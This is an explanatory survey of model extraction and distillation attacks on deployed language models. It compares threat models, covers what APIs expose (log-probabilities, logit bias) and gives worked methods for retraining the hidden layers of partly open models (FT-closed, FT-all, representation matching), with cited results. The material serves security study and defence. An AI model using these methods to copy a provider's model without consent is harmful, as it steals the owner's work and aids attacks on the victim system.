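# Model extraction and distillation attacks on deployed language models: what the attacker must know and what can be copied

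## What a language model exposes when it is deployed, and what copying it means

A model extraction attack copies a machine-learning model that someone else owns, using only what the model exposes when it is deployed. Attacks on large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually use distillation, in which the attacker sends many prompts, collects the answers and trains a second model to give similar ones. The original is called the victim model and the copy is called the replica. How closely the replica matches the victim depends partly on what the attacker can observe, which ranges from only the finished text to most of the victim's weights, the billions of numbers set during training.

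### From prompt to text

Software first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It then replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) from a learned table, so a prompt of n tokens becomes a matrix X with n rows.

The matrix then goes through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which every layer passes information between the tokens' vectors. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, write a model of L layers as a chain of functions, φ_L(… φ_2(φ_1(X)) …), and give each layer the simplified form

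φ(X) = X + A(X) · X

where A(X) is a matrix of attention weights. The layer computes these weights from X and from its own learned matrices, and they fix how much each token's new vector takes from the vectors of the other tokens. (Real layers also contain a small feed-forward network, which the simplified form omits.) The rows that travel from one layer to the next are the hidden vectors. "Bottom" layers sit near the input and "top" layers near the output.

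After the top layer, the model needs only the hidden vector at the last position to choose the next token. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write the whole computation for a prompt p as

f(p) = softmax(W · g(p))

Here g(p) is that last hidden vector, with h entries, and W is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product W · g(p) gives every token a raw score, its logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The vocabulary is much larger than h. In the first LLaMA models from Meta, h ranges from 4,096 to 8,192 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

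Finally, the serving software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the prompt and repeats the process. Before applying the softmax, the software divides the logits by a setting called temperature. At a low temperature, it picks the most likely token almost every time.

Someone who holds the weights can read every number in this chain. A customer of an API, a service that accepts prompts over the internet and returns results, sees the prompt, the sampled text, and sometimes a few of the probabilities in between. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page lists a parameter that returns the log-probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, and another that adds a bias between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens. Support varies by model, and some of the newest models don't return log-probabilities at all. According to OpenAI's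 *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the log-probability parameters whenever reasoning is on, and they can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

A reasoning trace is the full text that a model writes while working on a problem, before it answers. The large providers withhold this text. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that the company bills customers for reasoning tokens and reports their number, but supplies at most a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes a similar policy for Claude. No setting returns the raw trace, a different model writes the summary, and recent models return no reasoning text by default. Customers receive an encrypted copy of the trace to send back in later turns, but they cannot read it.

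### Four forms of deployment

Anyone can download and run a model with open weights, such as Meta's Llama 3, so an attacker has no need to extract it.

When a model is deployed through a text API, the weights stay on the provider's machines. The customer can only send inputs and receive outputs, which researchers call black-box access.

Some providers also offer fine-tuning through the API. Fine-tuning continues a model's training, usually on a much smaller dataset and with small adjustments to the weights, so that the model does a particular job better. The customer uploads examples, the provider runs the training, and the customer queries the resulting model without receiving its weights. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and existing customers will not be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned models will keep running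 until OpenAI retires their base models. Fine-tuning also matters to extraction because many private models are fine-tuned from public ones, and an attacker who knows which public model was used has much less left to find out.

In the fourth form, the model runs on the customer's own machines. Huang and colleagues have in mind customers such as healthcare organisations, whose regulators forbid them to send sensitive data to an outside service. But whoever controls a machine can read its memory and take the weights. Trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor, address this by isolating code and data from the rest of the machine and from its owner. Huang and colleagues judge that running a whole large model inside one takes too much computation, so researchers have proposed protecting only some of the layers. Among earlier designs, DarkneTZ protects only the final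 layer, and SAP protects all but the first six.

Such a model has a hidden part, whose weights stay secret, and an open part, which the customer can read and fine-tune. An attacker here has far more knowledge and access than an API customer. Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the architecture of both parts and the weights of the open part, and can record the vectors that leave the hidden part as well as the model's final output. Published attacks differ widely in how much the attacker knows.

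### Distillation and its two losses

The term "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), in which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean sought to compress models that were accurate but too slow to serve to many users. They trained a small "student" to imitate a large "teacher", which could be one model or a group of models. In one experiment, a single speech-recognition model labelled 58.9% of audio frames correctly, and an average of ten models labelled 61.1%. A student the size of one model, trained on the group's outputs, reached 60.8%.

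Hinton and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's probabilities as well as on the correct labels. A teacher shown a picture of a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a much smaller one to "carrot", and the ratio between the two provides some information about how the teacher generalises. Their experiment on handwritten digits shows how much information these small probabilities carry. They removed every 3 from the student's training data, yet after they corrected the student's bias against that digit, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

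For language models, Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, set out two losses. (A loss is the quantity that training pushes down.) Write q for the teacher's probabilities and p for the student's. The word-level loss is the cross-entropy between them, which at each position of the text is

−Σ_k q(k) · log p(k)

with the sum running over every token k in the vocabulary. Many papers write the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to p instead. The two differ by the entropy of q, which does not depend on the student, so they push the student's weights in exactly the same direction. In either form the loss needs the teacher's probabilities.

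Computing the sequence-level loss requires only text. The teacher produces an output ŷ for each input s, and the student is trained to make that output likely, with the loss −log p(ŷ | s). This is ordinary supervised training with the teacher's text in place of human-written text. Kim and Rush, who worked on machine translation, used a search procedure to find an output that the teacher gave a high probability. They point out that sampling from the teacher would also work, because the expected value of −log p over the teacher's samples equals the cross-entropy between the two models' distributions over whole texts. An API customer who samples at the model's normal temperature can therefore estimate this full cross-entropy, though with noise.

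In Kim and Rush's tests, students that learned from text alone did better than word-level students on English-to-German translation and about as well on Thai-to-English. An owner who withholds probabilities therefore rules out the word-level loss but not training on text, which can work just as well.

All of this is routine engineering when the teacher's owner does it or allows it, and an attack when the owner has not agreed. OpenAI's API reference, for example, has an option to store a model's outputs for use in the company's "model distillation" product. In *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) define the attacker as someone with black-box access and a limited number of queries, who collects pairs of prompts and answers and trains a surrogate to match those answers as closely as possible. Their definition includes the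 word "illicitly", but the rest of it also describes much legitimate distillation. They distinguish the two on technical grounds, writing that traditional distillation requires direct access to the teacher's parameters. This distinction seems too sharp, since a sequence-level student trains on text in both cases. They also mention allegations, some of them contested, that AI developers have built competitive models by distilling a rival's without permission.

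### Copying weights and copying behaviour

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) explains why, for many networks, no set of queries can recover the exact weights. Many networks use the ReLU function, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. In such a network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output. Neither does reordering the neurons within a layer. An attacker who sees only inputs and outputs can therefore at most identify a family of networks that all behave alike.

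Finding any member of that family is called functionally equivalent extraction, because the replica gives the same output as the victim on every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues did this for two-layer networks, but they also proved that some small networks have behaviour that appears on such a tiny fraction of the input space that an attacker would need exponentially many queries to find it. According to Carlini and colleagues, these methods do not carry over to language models because, among other reasons, the models are orders of magnitude larger and their prompts consist of discrete tokens, which an attacker cannot change by tiny amounts to measure the effect. Their own attack recovers only the last matrix, W, up to an unknown linear transformation. Zhao and colleagues consider complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters. In practice, then, copying a language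 model through an API means copying its behaviour.

Behaviour allows two different standards of success. Accuracy is how often the replica is right. Fidelity is how often it agrees with the victim, right or wrong. Suppose that a victim answers 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly, and consider two replicas:

- Replica A repeats all 80 correct answers and 15 of the 20 errors, and picks a different wrong option on the last 5. Its accuracy is 80% and its fidelity 95%.
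- Replica B answers correctly on 70 of the victim's 80 and goes wrong on the other 10. Of the victim's 20 errors it fixes 15 and repeats 5. Its accuracy is 85%, better than the victim's, and its fidelity is 75%.

Benchmark scores alone are weak evidence of fidelity. Two models that each score 80% on a 100-question benchmark are both right on at least 60 questions, so they agree on at least 60 and may agree on all 100. Huang and colleagues grade attacks by the distillation ratio, which is the replica's benchmark score divided by the victim's. The ratio is 1.00 for Replica A and 1.06 for Replica B. Because it compares only accuracy, a value near 1 does not mean that the replica makes the victim's mistakes.

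The standard that matters depends on the attacker's purpose, which Jagielski and colleagues divide into theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants a good model without paying to develop it, and would prefer a replica without the victim's errors. An attacker doing reconnaissance studies the replica to find inputs that make the victim fail, so a flaw in the replica is useful only if the victim has it too.

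### From prediction APIs to language models

Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek studied how to reverse-engineer simple classifiers in 2005, but the modern line of work starts with Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. Companies such as Amazon and BigML had begun to let customers train small models in the cloud and query them for predictions, and BigML and Google also let a model's owner charge other users for access. The services returned a confidence value with each prediction, and for some models that was enough to solve for the weights. A logistic regression on d input features computes

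P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

so the logarithm of P/(1 − P) equals w·x + β. Each query gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 random queries almost always settle them all. Against Amazon's service, with victims that they had trained in their own accounts, Tramèr and colleagues copied a digit classifier with 650 queries in 70 seconds. They then asked what would happen if the services returned bare labels. Extraction still worked, matching the victim on more than 99% of inputs, but took up to 100 times as many queries.

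Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, brought the attack to language models. Their victims were fine-tuned versions of BERT, a language model whose pre-trained weights Google had published, and their attacker fine-tuned the same public model on the victim's answers. The attacker had none of the victim's training data. Nonsense made of random words worked surprisingly well as queries, and text from Wikipedia worked better:

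| Task | Queries | Victim's accuracy | Replica's accuracy | Agreement with victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a sentence | 67,349 | 93.1% | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 392,702 | 85.8% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| Yes/no questions on a passage | 9,427 | 76.1% | 66.8% | 72.5% |
| Yes/no questions, 50 times the data | 471,350 | 76.1% | 72.7% | 84.7% |

The most expensive of these attacks would have cost about $516 at the API prices of the time. Hiding the probabilities barely protected the victim model. Using labels alone reduced the replica's accuracy by 0.1 points for sentiment and 0.7 points for sentence implication.

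In the two rows for yes/no questions, fifty times as much data raised the replica's accuracy by 6 points and its agreement with the victim (fidelity) by 12. Since a yes/no question has only one wrong answer, the figures also imply that the replica repeated about 62% of the victim's errors with the smaller dataset and 75% with the larger.

Agreement also depends heavily on the inputs. Krishna and colleagues copied a model that finds the answer to a question within a passage, and the replica kept 95% of the victim's score on the standard test. On fresh Wikipedia-based queries, the kind the attacker had trained it on, its answers overlapped with the victim's by only 59 points out of 100. This is partly because training leaves a model's behaviour on strange inputs largely to chance, which makes that behaviour hard for a replica to learn from examples. When the researchers trained the victim five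 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, the five versions overlapped by about 90 points on normal questions but by 53 on the Wikipedia-based ones. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the best replica agreed with the victim only 93.4% of the time, even though the attacker had the victim's full training data and settings.

The models Krishna et al. attacked each did one narrow task with an obvious test, whereas a chat model answers many kinds of questions. A copy of a chat model may match it on one ability but fall far behind on another.

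## What the attacker is assumed to know

In security research, a threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Published attacks on language models start from very different threat models, so comparing their success rates means little without checking what each attacker had to work with. Eight kinds of knowledge matter:

- the architecture, meaning the number, type and width of the layers, without the weights
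- the weights of the open part, if the model has one
- the public base model, meaning the published weights that the owner fine-tuned to make the victim
- the vectors that leave the hidden part, one for each token
- the probabilities of the next token, for the whole vocabulary or for a few likely tokens
- the text of the answers
- the victim's training data
- prompts from the right distribution, meaning inputs similar to those on which the replica has to do well

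Some kinds of knowledge let an attacker work out others. Suppose an owner hides the first two layers of a model and leaves the rest open. An attacker who records the vectors leaving the second layer can feed them through the open layers and compute the probability of every token, even if the serving software shows only text. With only text, an attacker can estimate the probabilities by sending the same prompt many times, but cannot recover the vectors from them.

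Base models are easy to obtain, usually without their training data. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) lists Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4 and Google's Gemma 4 among the models whose developers publish the weights but keep the data closed.

### The FT-closed threat model

Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the architecture of both the open and hidden parts of the model, knows the weights of the open part, and can record the whole model's final output and the vectors that leave the hidden part. To rebuild the missing weights, the attacker replaces the hidden part with a randomly initialized module of the same architecture and trains it on the recorded data. In FT-closed, the module is trained with the whole model's outputs as labels while the open part stays frozen. FT-all uses the same labels but also trains the open part. In representation matching, which the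 paper calls SEM, the module learns to reproduce the hidden part's vectors, and the open part is not used in training. All three attacks assume the same knowledge, but only SEM trains on the vectors.

The attacker wants to find weaknesses in the replica and exploit them in the victim and related models. This is reconnaissance in Jagielski and colleagues' sense, so the paper's distillation ratios are only indirect evidence of how well an attack serves this purpose.

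The threat model also makes favorable assumptions about the attacker's prompts. The mathematical analysis assumes that the attacker's data come from the same distribution as the questions used to test the replica. The match is looser in the experiments. The basic attack uses 51,000 examples, half from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, and half from the training questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The sixteen tests of the replica include MMLU but also cover mathematics, programming and trivia.

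For comparison, Huang and colleagues attack a "fully secured" model, in which every layer is hidden. They treat this as a black-box setting but still tell the attacker the architecture. Their method depends on it, because the attacker always fills the gap with a module of the same design. When the gap is the whole model, the attacker must train a complete network of that design from random weights. Holding the architecture fixed also makes the comparison fair, since the deployments then differ mainly in which layers the owner hides. (With no open part left, FT-closed and FT-all become the same attack.)

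This baseline is a poor model of someone attacking a commercial API. The baseline attacker knows the architecture, which providers often keep secret, but starts from random weights, whereas a real attacker would fine-tune a capable public model. A low score for the fully secured model is therefore not evidence that a text API would protect it.

### Six attacks compared

The table below compares these three attacks with three others. The column on private fine-tunes is based on *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021). The attacked models are text classifiers, each made of a public encoder, which turns text into a vector, and a private final layer, which assigns the vector to a class. The probability-based attack is Carlini and colleagues' attack on a model's last layer. Text-only distillation follows Zhao and colleagues' black-box definition,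 restricted to APIs that return only text.

| What the attacker knows or sees | FT-closed | FT-all | Representation matching (SEM) | Attack on a private fine-tune | Probability-based attack | Text-only distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only the form of the last layer | No |
| Weights of the open part | Yes, kept frozen | Yes, trained further | Yes, not used in training | No open part | No open part | No open part |
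| Public base model | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Yes | No | No |
| Vectors leaving the hidden part | Seen, not used | Seen, not used | Yes | No | No | No |
| Token probabilities | Can compute them | Can compute them | Can compute them | Class probabilities instead | Yes, or a way to infer them | No |
| Text of the answers | Yes | Yes | Seen, not used | No, the victim returns classes | Not used | Yes |
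| Victim's training data | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Prompts similar to the test | Partly | Partly | Partly | Helpful | No, random prompts work | Yes |

None of the six attackers has the victim's training data, though some earlier work assumed an attacker who did. In a 2023 study on stealing text-embedding models, the attacker knew both the victim's architecture and its training data. Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) object in *Can't Hide Behind the API* that real APIs often reveal neither.

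The table leaves out how much the attacker can query the model. Zhao and colleagues cover this with a single query budget. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) separates the number of calls from the number of distinct prompts, and adds an interface profile that lists the API's input and output channels.

### Black-box, grey-box, semi-white-box and semi-open

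Researchers use these words loosely, and the same word can stand for quite different attackers.

A black-box attacker sends inputs and reads outputs but does not know the model's weights. The type of output varies widely between studies. The attacker receives plain text in the strictest setting that Libon and colleagues consider, and log-probabilities in much of Carlini and colleagues' work. Tamber and colleagues copied commercial embedding models, which turn a text into a vector for use in search, so each output is a list of 1,024 or 3,072 numbers.

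"Grey-box" has at least three meanings. In Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, the attacker can query the victim and also has the weights of the public encoder from which the owner built it. These are an older version of most of the victim's weights, and any of them may be slightly wrong. *Enhancing the Resilience of LLMs Against Grey-Box Extractions* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper that preceded the one on FT-closed, uses the word for models that are partly private and partly exposed, so the attacker has the victim's exact weights for some layers and none for the others. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025), a "gray-box" attacker sees only an API and its probabilities. Most researchers would call this black-box, and a comment in the paper's own sample code calls the API a "black-box teacher". The word is most useful as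 a broad name for any setting in which the attacker knows some of the weights.

In their later paper, Huang and colleagues call the same partly hidden models "semi-open", which describes how the models are deployed but does not specify what else an attacker might know.

*Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a "semi-white-box" attacker as one who knows the architecture and pre-trained weights of a model being fine-tuned, but not its exact weights at any step of the training. This is close to Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues' grey-box setting, but the attack has a different goal. Qin and colleagues study split learning, in which a customer and a model vendor fine-tune a model together so that the customer need not hand over private text. In one example, the customer runs the first two and last two of the model's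 32 blocks, and the vendor runs the 28 in between. The two sides exchange vectors and gradients, which are used to update the weights. The attacker is the vendor's server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the data passing through. It has full access to the middle blocks and semi-white-box access to the customer's blocks.

This attacker wants to reconstruct the customer's private training text and doesn't need to copy the model, because it already has most of it. Qin and colleagues score the attack by how closely the reconstructed text matches the original, so their success rates are not evidence about how well anyone can copy a model. The idea of semi-white-box access also applies to model extraction.

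Huang and colleagues use the abbreviation SEM for representation matching, an attack they credit to Tamber and colleagues' work on embedding models. The abbreviation could be misread as short for "semi-white-box", but the original attack was black-box.

### Which knowledge changes the attack most

Knowing the right weights makes the largest difference in these experiments. Meta's Llama2-70B has 80 layers. When its owner hid only the last one, Huang and colleagues' FT-all attack achieved an average distillation ratio of 0.78. When the owner hid every layer, the ratio fell to 0.23, although the attacker still knew the architecture. Which layers are hidden matters as well as how many, since hiding only a few of the first layers reduced the ratio to 0.22.

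The weights the attacker knows must also be current. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues first attacked classifiers whose owner had left the public encoder unchanged and trained only the final layer. The attacker could compute that layer's inputs exactly and solve linear equations for its weights, much as Tramèr and colleagues had done with logistic regression. After 769 queries to a sentiment classifier, the replica agreed with the victim on every test input. When the owner had fine-tuned the encoder too, the same method reached only 83% agreement, even with 1,821 queries. On the harder task of deciding which of three relations holds between two sentences, agreement was 44%. Fine-tuning the encoder also raised the sentiment classifier's own accuracy from 75% to 91%, so owners have good reason to do it even if they aren't worried about extraction.

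These results limit how far one can rely on Qin and colleagues' "not-too-far" assumption. It holds that fine-tuning barely alters the features a model learned in pre-training, so an attacker with the old weights can do almost as well as one with the new weights. Their experiments support this for reconstructing text, but they tested only light fine-tuning of at most 600 steps, with two examples per step and a method that trains only a small set of added weights. Even then, the old weights may differ too much from the new ones for an attacker to copy a classifier by solving equations.

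A good guess at the base model may be enough to help. Tamber and colleagues trained replicas of two commercial embedding models, one from Cohere and one from OpenAI, starting in both cases from Google's public BERT. They suspected that Cohere had also started from BERT, because the company had published a BERT tokenizer for the model and limited inputs to 512 tokens. On a measure of search quality that runs from 0 to 100, the replicas scored as follows:

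| Victim | Victim's score | Replica, 100,000 examples | Replica, 8.7 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 71.1 | 67.5 | 71.4 |
| OpenAI | 71.7 | 59.4 | 68.6 |

The Cohere model was clearly easier to copy. The shared starting point is a plausible but unproven explanation, because the comparison covers only two victim models, which also differ in other ways, such as vector length.

Prompts from the right distribution matter most when the attacker can make only a few queries. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues built two replicas of the fine-tuned sentiment classifier, one by querying it with 1,536 real sentences and the other with 1,536 random strings. On real test sentences, the replica built from real sentences agreed with the victim 81% of the time, and the one built from random strings 63%. On random inputs, they agreed with it 89% and 90% of the time, respectively.

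Access to token probabilities determines which attacks are possible. Carlini and colleagues' method for recovering the last layer needs these probabilities, or at least a setting that lets the attacker infer them. An attacker who only wants to copy the model's behaviour often doesn't need them. Krishna and colleagues found that labels alone could be enough.

The vectors leaving the hidden part contain by far the most detail. In the 7-billion-parameter version of the first LLaMA, each has 4,096 entries, so a prompt of 500 tokens yields about two million numbers, whereas each token of a text answer is a single choice from 32,000. But Huang and colleagues' attackers gained nothing from training on these vectors. On Llama2-70B with the last layer hidden, representation matching, which trains on them, reached a ratio of 0.77, compared with 0.78 for FT-closed. With a few early layers hidden, both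 ratios were between 0.22 and 0.23.

Access to these vectors is still a much stronger assumption than knowledge of the architecture. An architecture is a short description that stays the same for every query, and it can leak or be worked out. Carlini and colleagues confirmed the width of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, from API outputs for under $20, and Cohere's tokenizer gave Tamber and colleagues a strong hint about its embedding model. Attackers can also do without this knowledge. Huang and colleagues cite research in which copying the hidden part's architecture made distillation more effective, but *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a Llama model on a Qwen model's outputs in one experiment, because in realistic attacks the copy and the original come from different families.

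To see the vectors, by contrast, an attacker needs a channel into the running model that delivers new data with every query. An attacker who sees them learns part of the architecture, because their length is the model's width, but knowing the architecture doesn't reveal the vectors' values. A text API doesn't need to return the vectors, but the owner of a semi-open model with hidden first layers must send them to the customer's machine, where the open layers take them as input.

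## How the hidden part of a partly open model is retrained

*Position* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, uses the same three attacks: FT-closed, FT-all and representation matching (SEM). The attacks differ in how the attacker corrects the module that replaces the hidden layers.

### FT-closed step by step

Suppose that the owner of Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, hides only layer 1. The attacker holds layers 2 to 32 and lacks about 200 million weights. FT-closed then runs as follows:

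1. The attacker sends prompts to the complete model and records each prompt x with the victim's output y.
2. The attacker builds a layer with the same architecture as layer 1, fills it with random weights and places it under the open layers. The assembled model now produces nonsense, because layers 2 to 32 receive vectors unlike any that they received in training.
3. The attacker runs a batch of recorded prompts through the assembled model and computes the loss, which is high wherever the model gives a low probability to the victim's output.
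4. Backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight in a network affects the loss, starts at the output and moves down through layers 32, 31 and so on until it reaches the new layer.
5. The attacker changes the new layer's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, leaves all the other weights alone, and returns to step 3 with the next batch.

The open weights matter most in step 4. Write N for the new module, θ for its weights and v for the vectors it produces, and write G for the open layers above it and ℓ for the loss. The chain rule gives the gradient, which tells the attacker how to change θ, as a product:

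∂ℓ/∂θ = (∂ℓ/∂G) · (∂G/∂v) · (∂v/∂θ)

The middle factor measures how a small change in v would change the output. It turns an error in the output into a correction for the vectors further down. The attacker can compute it because G consists of the victim's own layers. Someone who attacks a text API cannot compute this factor for the victim and must learn everything from the answers.

Freezing the open layers saves memory because the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) keeps records only for the weights it changes, but each step still has to run the whole model forwards and backwards. If the owner hides the last layer instead, the open layers supply the new layer's inputs, and errors reach the new layer through little more than the final matrix that turns vectors into logits.

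### The three losses

Write H(x) for the vectors that leave the victim's hidden part, w for the weights of the open part, and p(y | x; θ, w) for the probability that the assembled replica gives to the output y. With m recorded examples, the attacker solves one of these problems:

- FT-closed: choose θ to minimise −(1/m) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ, w)
- FT-all: choose θ and w to minimise −(1/m) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ, w)
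- SEM: choose θ to minimise (1/m) Σ ‖N(xᵢ; θ) − H(xᵢ)‖²

| | FT-closed | FT-all | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| New module's weights | Move, from random values | Move, from random values | Move, from random values |
| Open part's weights | Stay fixed | Move, from the victim's values | Play no role in training |
| Training signal | Victim's outputs | Victim's outputs | Vectors leaving the hidden part |
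| Numbers to match per token | One choice of token | One choice of token | Every entry of the vector |

The first two lines use the sequence-level loss because Huang and colleagues refer to the victim's "semantic output", which most likely means its text. An attacker who has worked out the victim's token probabilities could use the word-level loss instead.

SEM takes little compute per step, since the attacker trains one small module and never runs the open layers. However, its loss weights errors in every entry of the vector equally, although the open layers may suppress some errors and magnify others. FT-closed weights each error by its effect on the final output. Huang and colleagues suspect that SEM did no better than the other attacks because it focuses only on the hidden module.

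### A worked example with two matrices

A model with no nonlinear steps makes the differences easy to see. Let the victim compute BAx, where x is a pair of numbers, the attacker knows B, and A is hidden. Writing each matrix row by row, let

A = [[2, 0], [1, 1]] and B = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]

The attacker queries the unit vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and gets back (3, 1) and (1, 1). B's first output is the sum of its two inputs, and its second output is its second input unchanged, so the attacker can undo B by subtracting the second output from the first. This gives (2, 1) and (0, 1), the two columns of A, so two queries reveal all four hidden numbers.

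Now let B = [[1, 1], [0, 0]]. The same queries return (3, 0) and (1, 0). The attacker learns that the entries in A's two columns add up to 3 and 1, respectively. No further query can help, because every input is a combination of the two unit vectors. Replacing A with [[3, 1], [0, 0]], [[10, −5], [−7, 6]], or any of infinitely many other matrices reproduces the victim's output on every input.

An attacker who trains by gradient descent, as in FT-closed, runs into the same limit. For a guess Â and squared error on these two queries, the gradient is proportional to

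BᵀB(Â − A)

With B = [[1, 1], [0, 0]], every entry of BᵀB is 1, so each update adds the same numbers to both rows of Â. Training brings the sum of the rows to (3, 1) but never changes the difference between them. If the random starting point is [[0.4, −0.2], [0, 0.6]], training ends at [[1.7, 0.1], [1.3, 0.9]], and another random seed would give a different result. Even the invertible B slows training down, because it makes some combinations of errors shrink about seven times as fast as others.

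SEM recovers A in both cases. The attacker sees Ax directly, so the calculation doesn't involve B and all errors shrink at the same rate. FT-all can't uniquely determine A in either case, because the attacker may change B too. Replacing B with the identity matrix and setting Â to the product BA fits the outputs perfectly, even though both matrices are wrong. In practice FT-all starts from the true B and may stay near it, but the loss doesn't keep it there.

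Even though Â is wrong, the replica behaves exactly like the victim while B stays unchanged. But owners offer partly open models so that customers can fine-tune the open part. Suppose B is changed from [[1, 1], [0, 0]] to the identity matrix in both models. For the input (1, 0), the victim now returns (2, 1), while the replica trained above returns (1.7, 1.3). A replica that matched the victim perfectly may therefore stop matching it after both are customised in the same way.

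### What changes in a real transformer

Outputs reveal the hidden part only as far as the open layers preserve differences between hidden vectors. If two sets of hidden vectors always produce the same output, FT-closed cannot distinguish them, and if they produce nearly the same output, it learns the difference slowly.

The example's arithmetic does not apply to a transformer, because B is one fixed matrix, whereas the effect of a transformer's open layers on a small change in the vectors depends on the prompt. Varied prompts can therefore reveal differences that a single prompt does not, but no small, known number of queries is enough. The attacker also cannot invert the open layers with a formula and has to use gradient descent, which may settle on a poor solution even when a better one exists.

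The hidden vectors don't uniquely determine the weights. In Huang and colleagues' simplified layer, two learned matrices, Q and K, set the attention weights, but only their product QKᵀ affects the output. Multiplying Q by any invertible matrix M and K by the transpose of M's inverse leaves that product unchanged. An attacker who matches every vector perfectly has therefore copied what the layer does without learning Q or K.

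A failed FT-closed attack is therefore hard to interpret, because the outputs may have carried too little information or training may have failed to extract it. Comparing the attack with SEM helps, because SEM does not depend on how much information passes through the open layers. When Huang and colleagues hid a few early layers of Llama2-70B, both attacks did about equally badly, which suggests that missing information in the outputs does not fully explain the failure. The amount of data, the training settings or the way later layers magnify small errors probably matters too.

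### How Huang and colleagues ran the attacks

The five main victim models were Llama2-70B-chat (80 layers), Llama2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B (32 layers each), and Microsoft's Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters, 32 layers) and Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters, 24 layers). All five are public, but the researchers treated part of each as secret for the experiment.

For the basic attack, the researchers put the 51,000 Alpaca and MMLU examples into fixed templates and used inputs of 512 tokens. The MMLU examples came from its auxiliary training data, a supplementary collection of exam questions. For FT-closed and FT-all, Huang and colleagues used a common optimiser called AdamW with settings that they took from Meta's report on Llama 2. For SEM they used mean squared error and quite different settings:

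| Setting | FT-closed and FT-all | SEM, early layers hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Initial or peak learning rate (step size) | 0.00002 | 0.00015 |
| Schedule | Cosine | Linear, with 500 warm-up steps |
| Weight decay (a pull towards zero) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Examples per update | 128 | 32 |
| Passes over the data | 3 for the 70B model, 5 for the rest | 30 |
| Updates, for 51,000 examples | About 1,200 or 2,000 | About 48,000 |

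The last row follows from the others, assuming SEM used the same 51,000 examples. The SEM module thus received at least 24 times as many updates as FT-closed, with a higher peak learning rate. Comparing the two methods therefore also compares their training recipes.

The FT-closed recipe looks weak for its purpose. Its learning rate of 0.00002 is typical for adjusting a model that already works, but the new module starts from random weights, which usually need larger steps. The fully secured baseline is the extreme case, since it trains all 70 billion weights from scratch in about 1,200 updates. Huang and colleagues note that the 70B model's training loss had stabilised after three passes, but this is weak evidence that the training was sufficient. A cosine schedule shrinks the learning rate as training goes on, so the loss tends to level off whether or not the module could have learned more.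 They ran the 70B attacks with only one random seed, compared with three for the smaller models.

SEM worked differently for SAP, which leaves only the first six layers open. The replacement module took layer six's output vectors as input and learned to reproduce the model's final logits over five passes through the data. The paper gives no SEM settings for a model with only its last layer hidden.

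### Whose answers did the replica learn from?

By definition, FT-closed uses the victim's outputs as labels, but it is not clear from Huang and colleagues' description of their experiments whether they did this. They explain how they sampled and formatted the two datasets, both of which already contain answers, but don't mention having the victim generate new ones. For SEM, in contrast, they state that they collected the hidden vectors and paired them with the inputs. Their formal analysis also defines the attack set as pairs of inputs and labels from a distribution on which the victim performs well, and uses the same labels as the ground truth for scoring the replica.

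A replica of Llama2-7B scored higher than its victim on MMLU, which is weak evidence that the datasets supplied the labels. The higher score is easier to explain if the replica trained on correct answers to similar exam questions than if it trained on the victim's outputs. However, training on the victim's outputs could also improve the score, for instance by teaching the replica the expected answer format.

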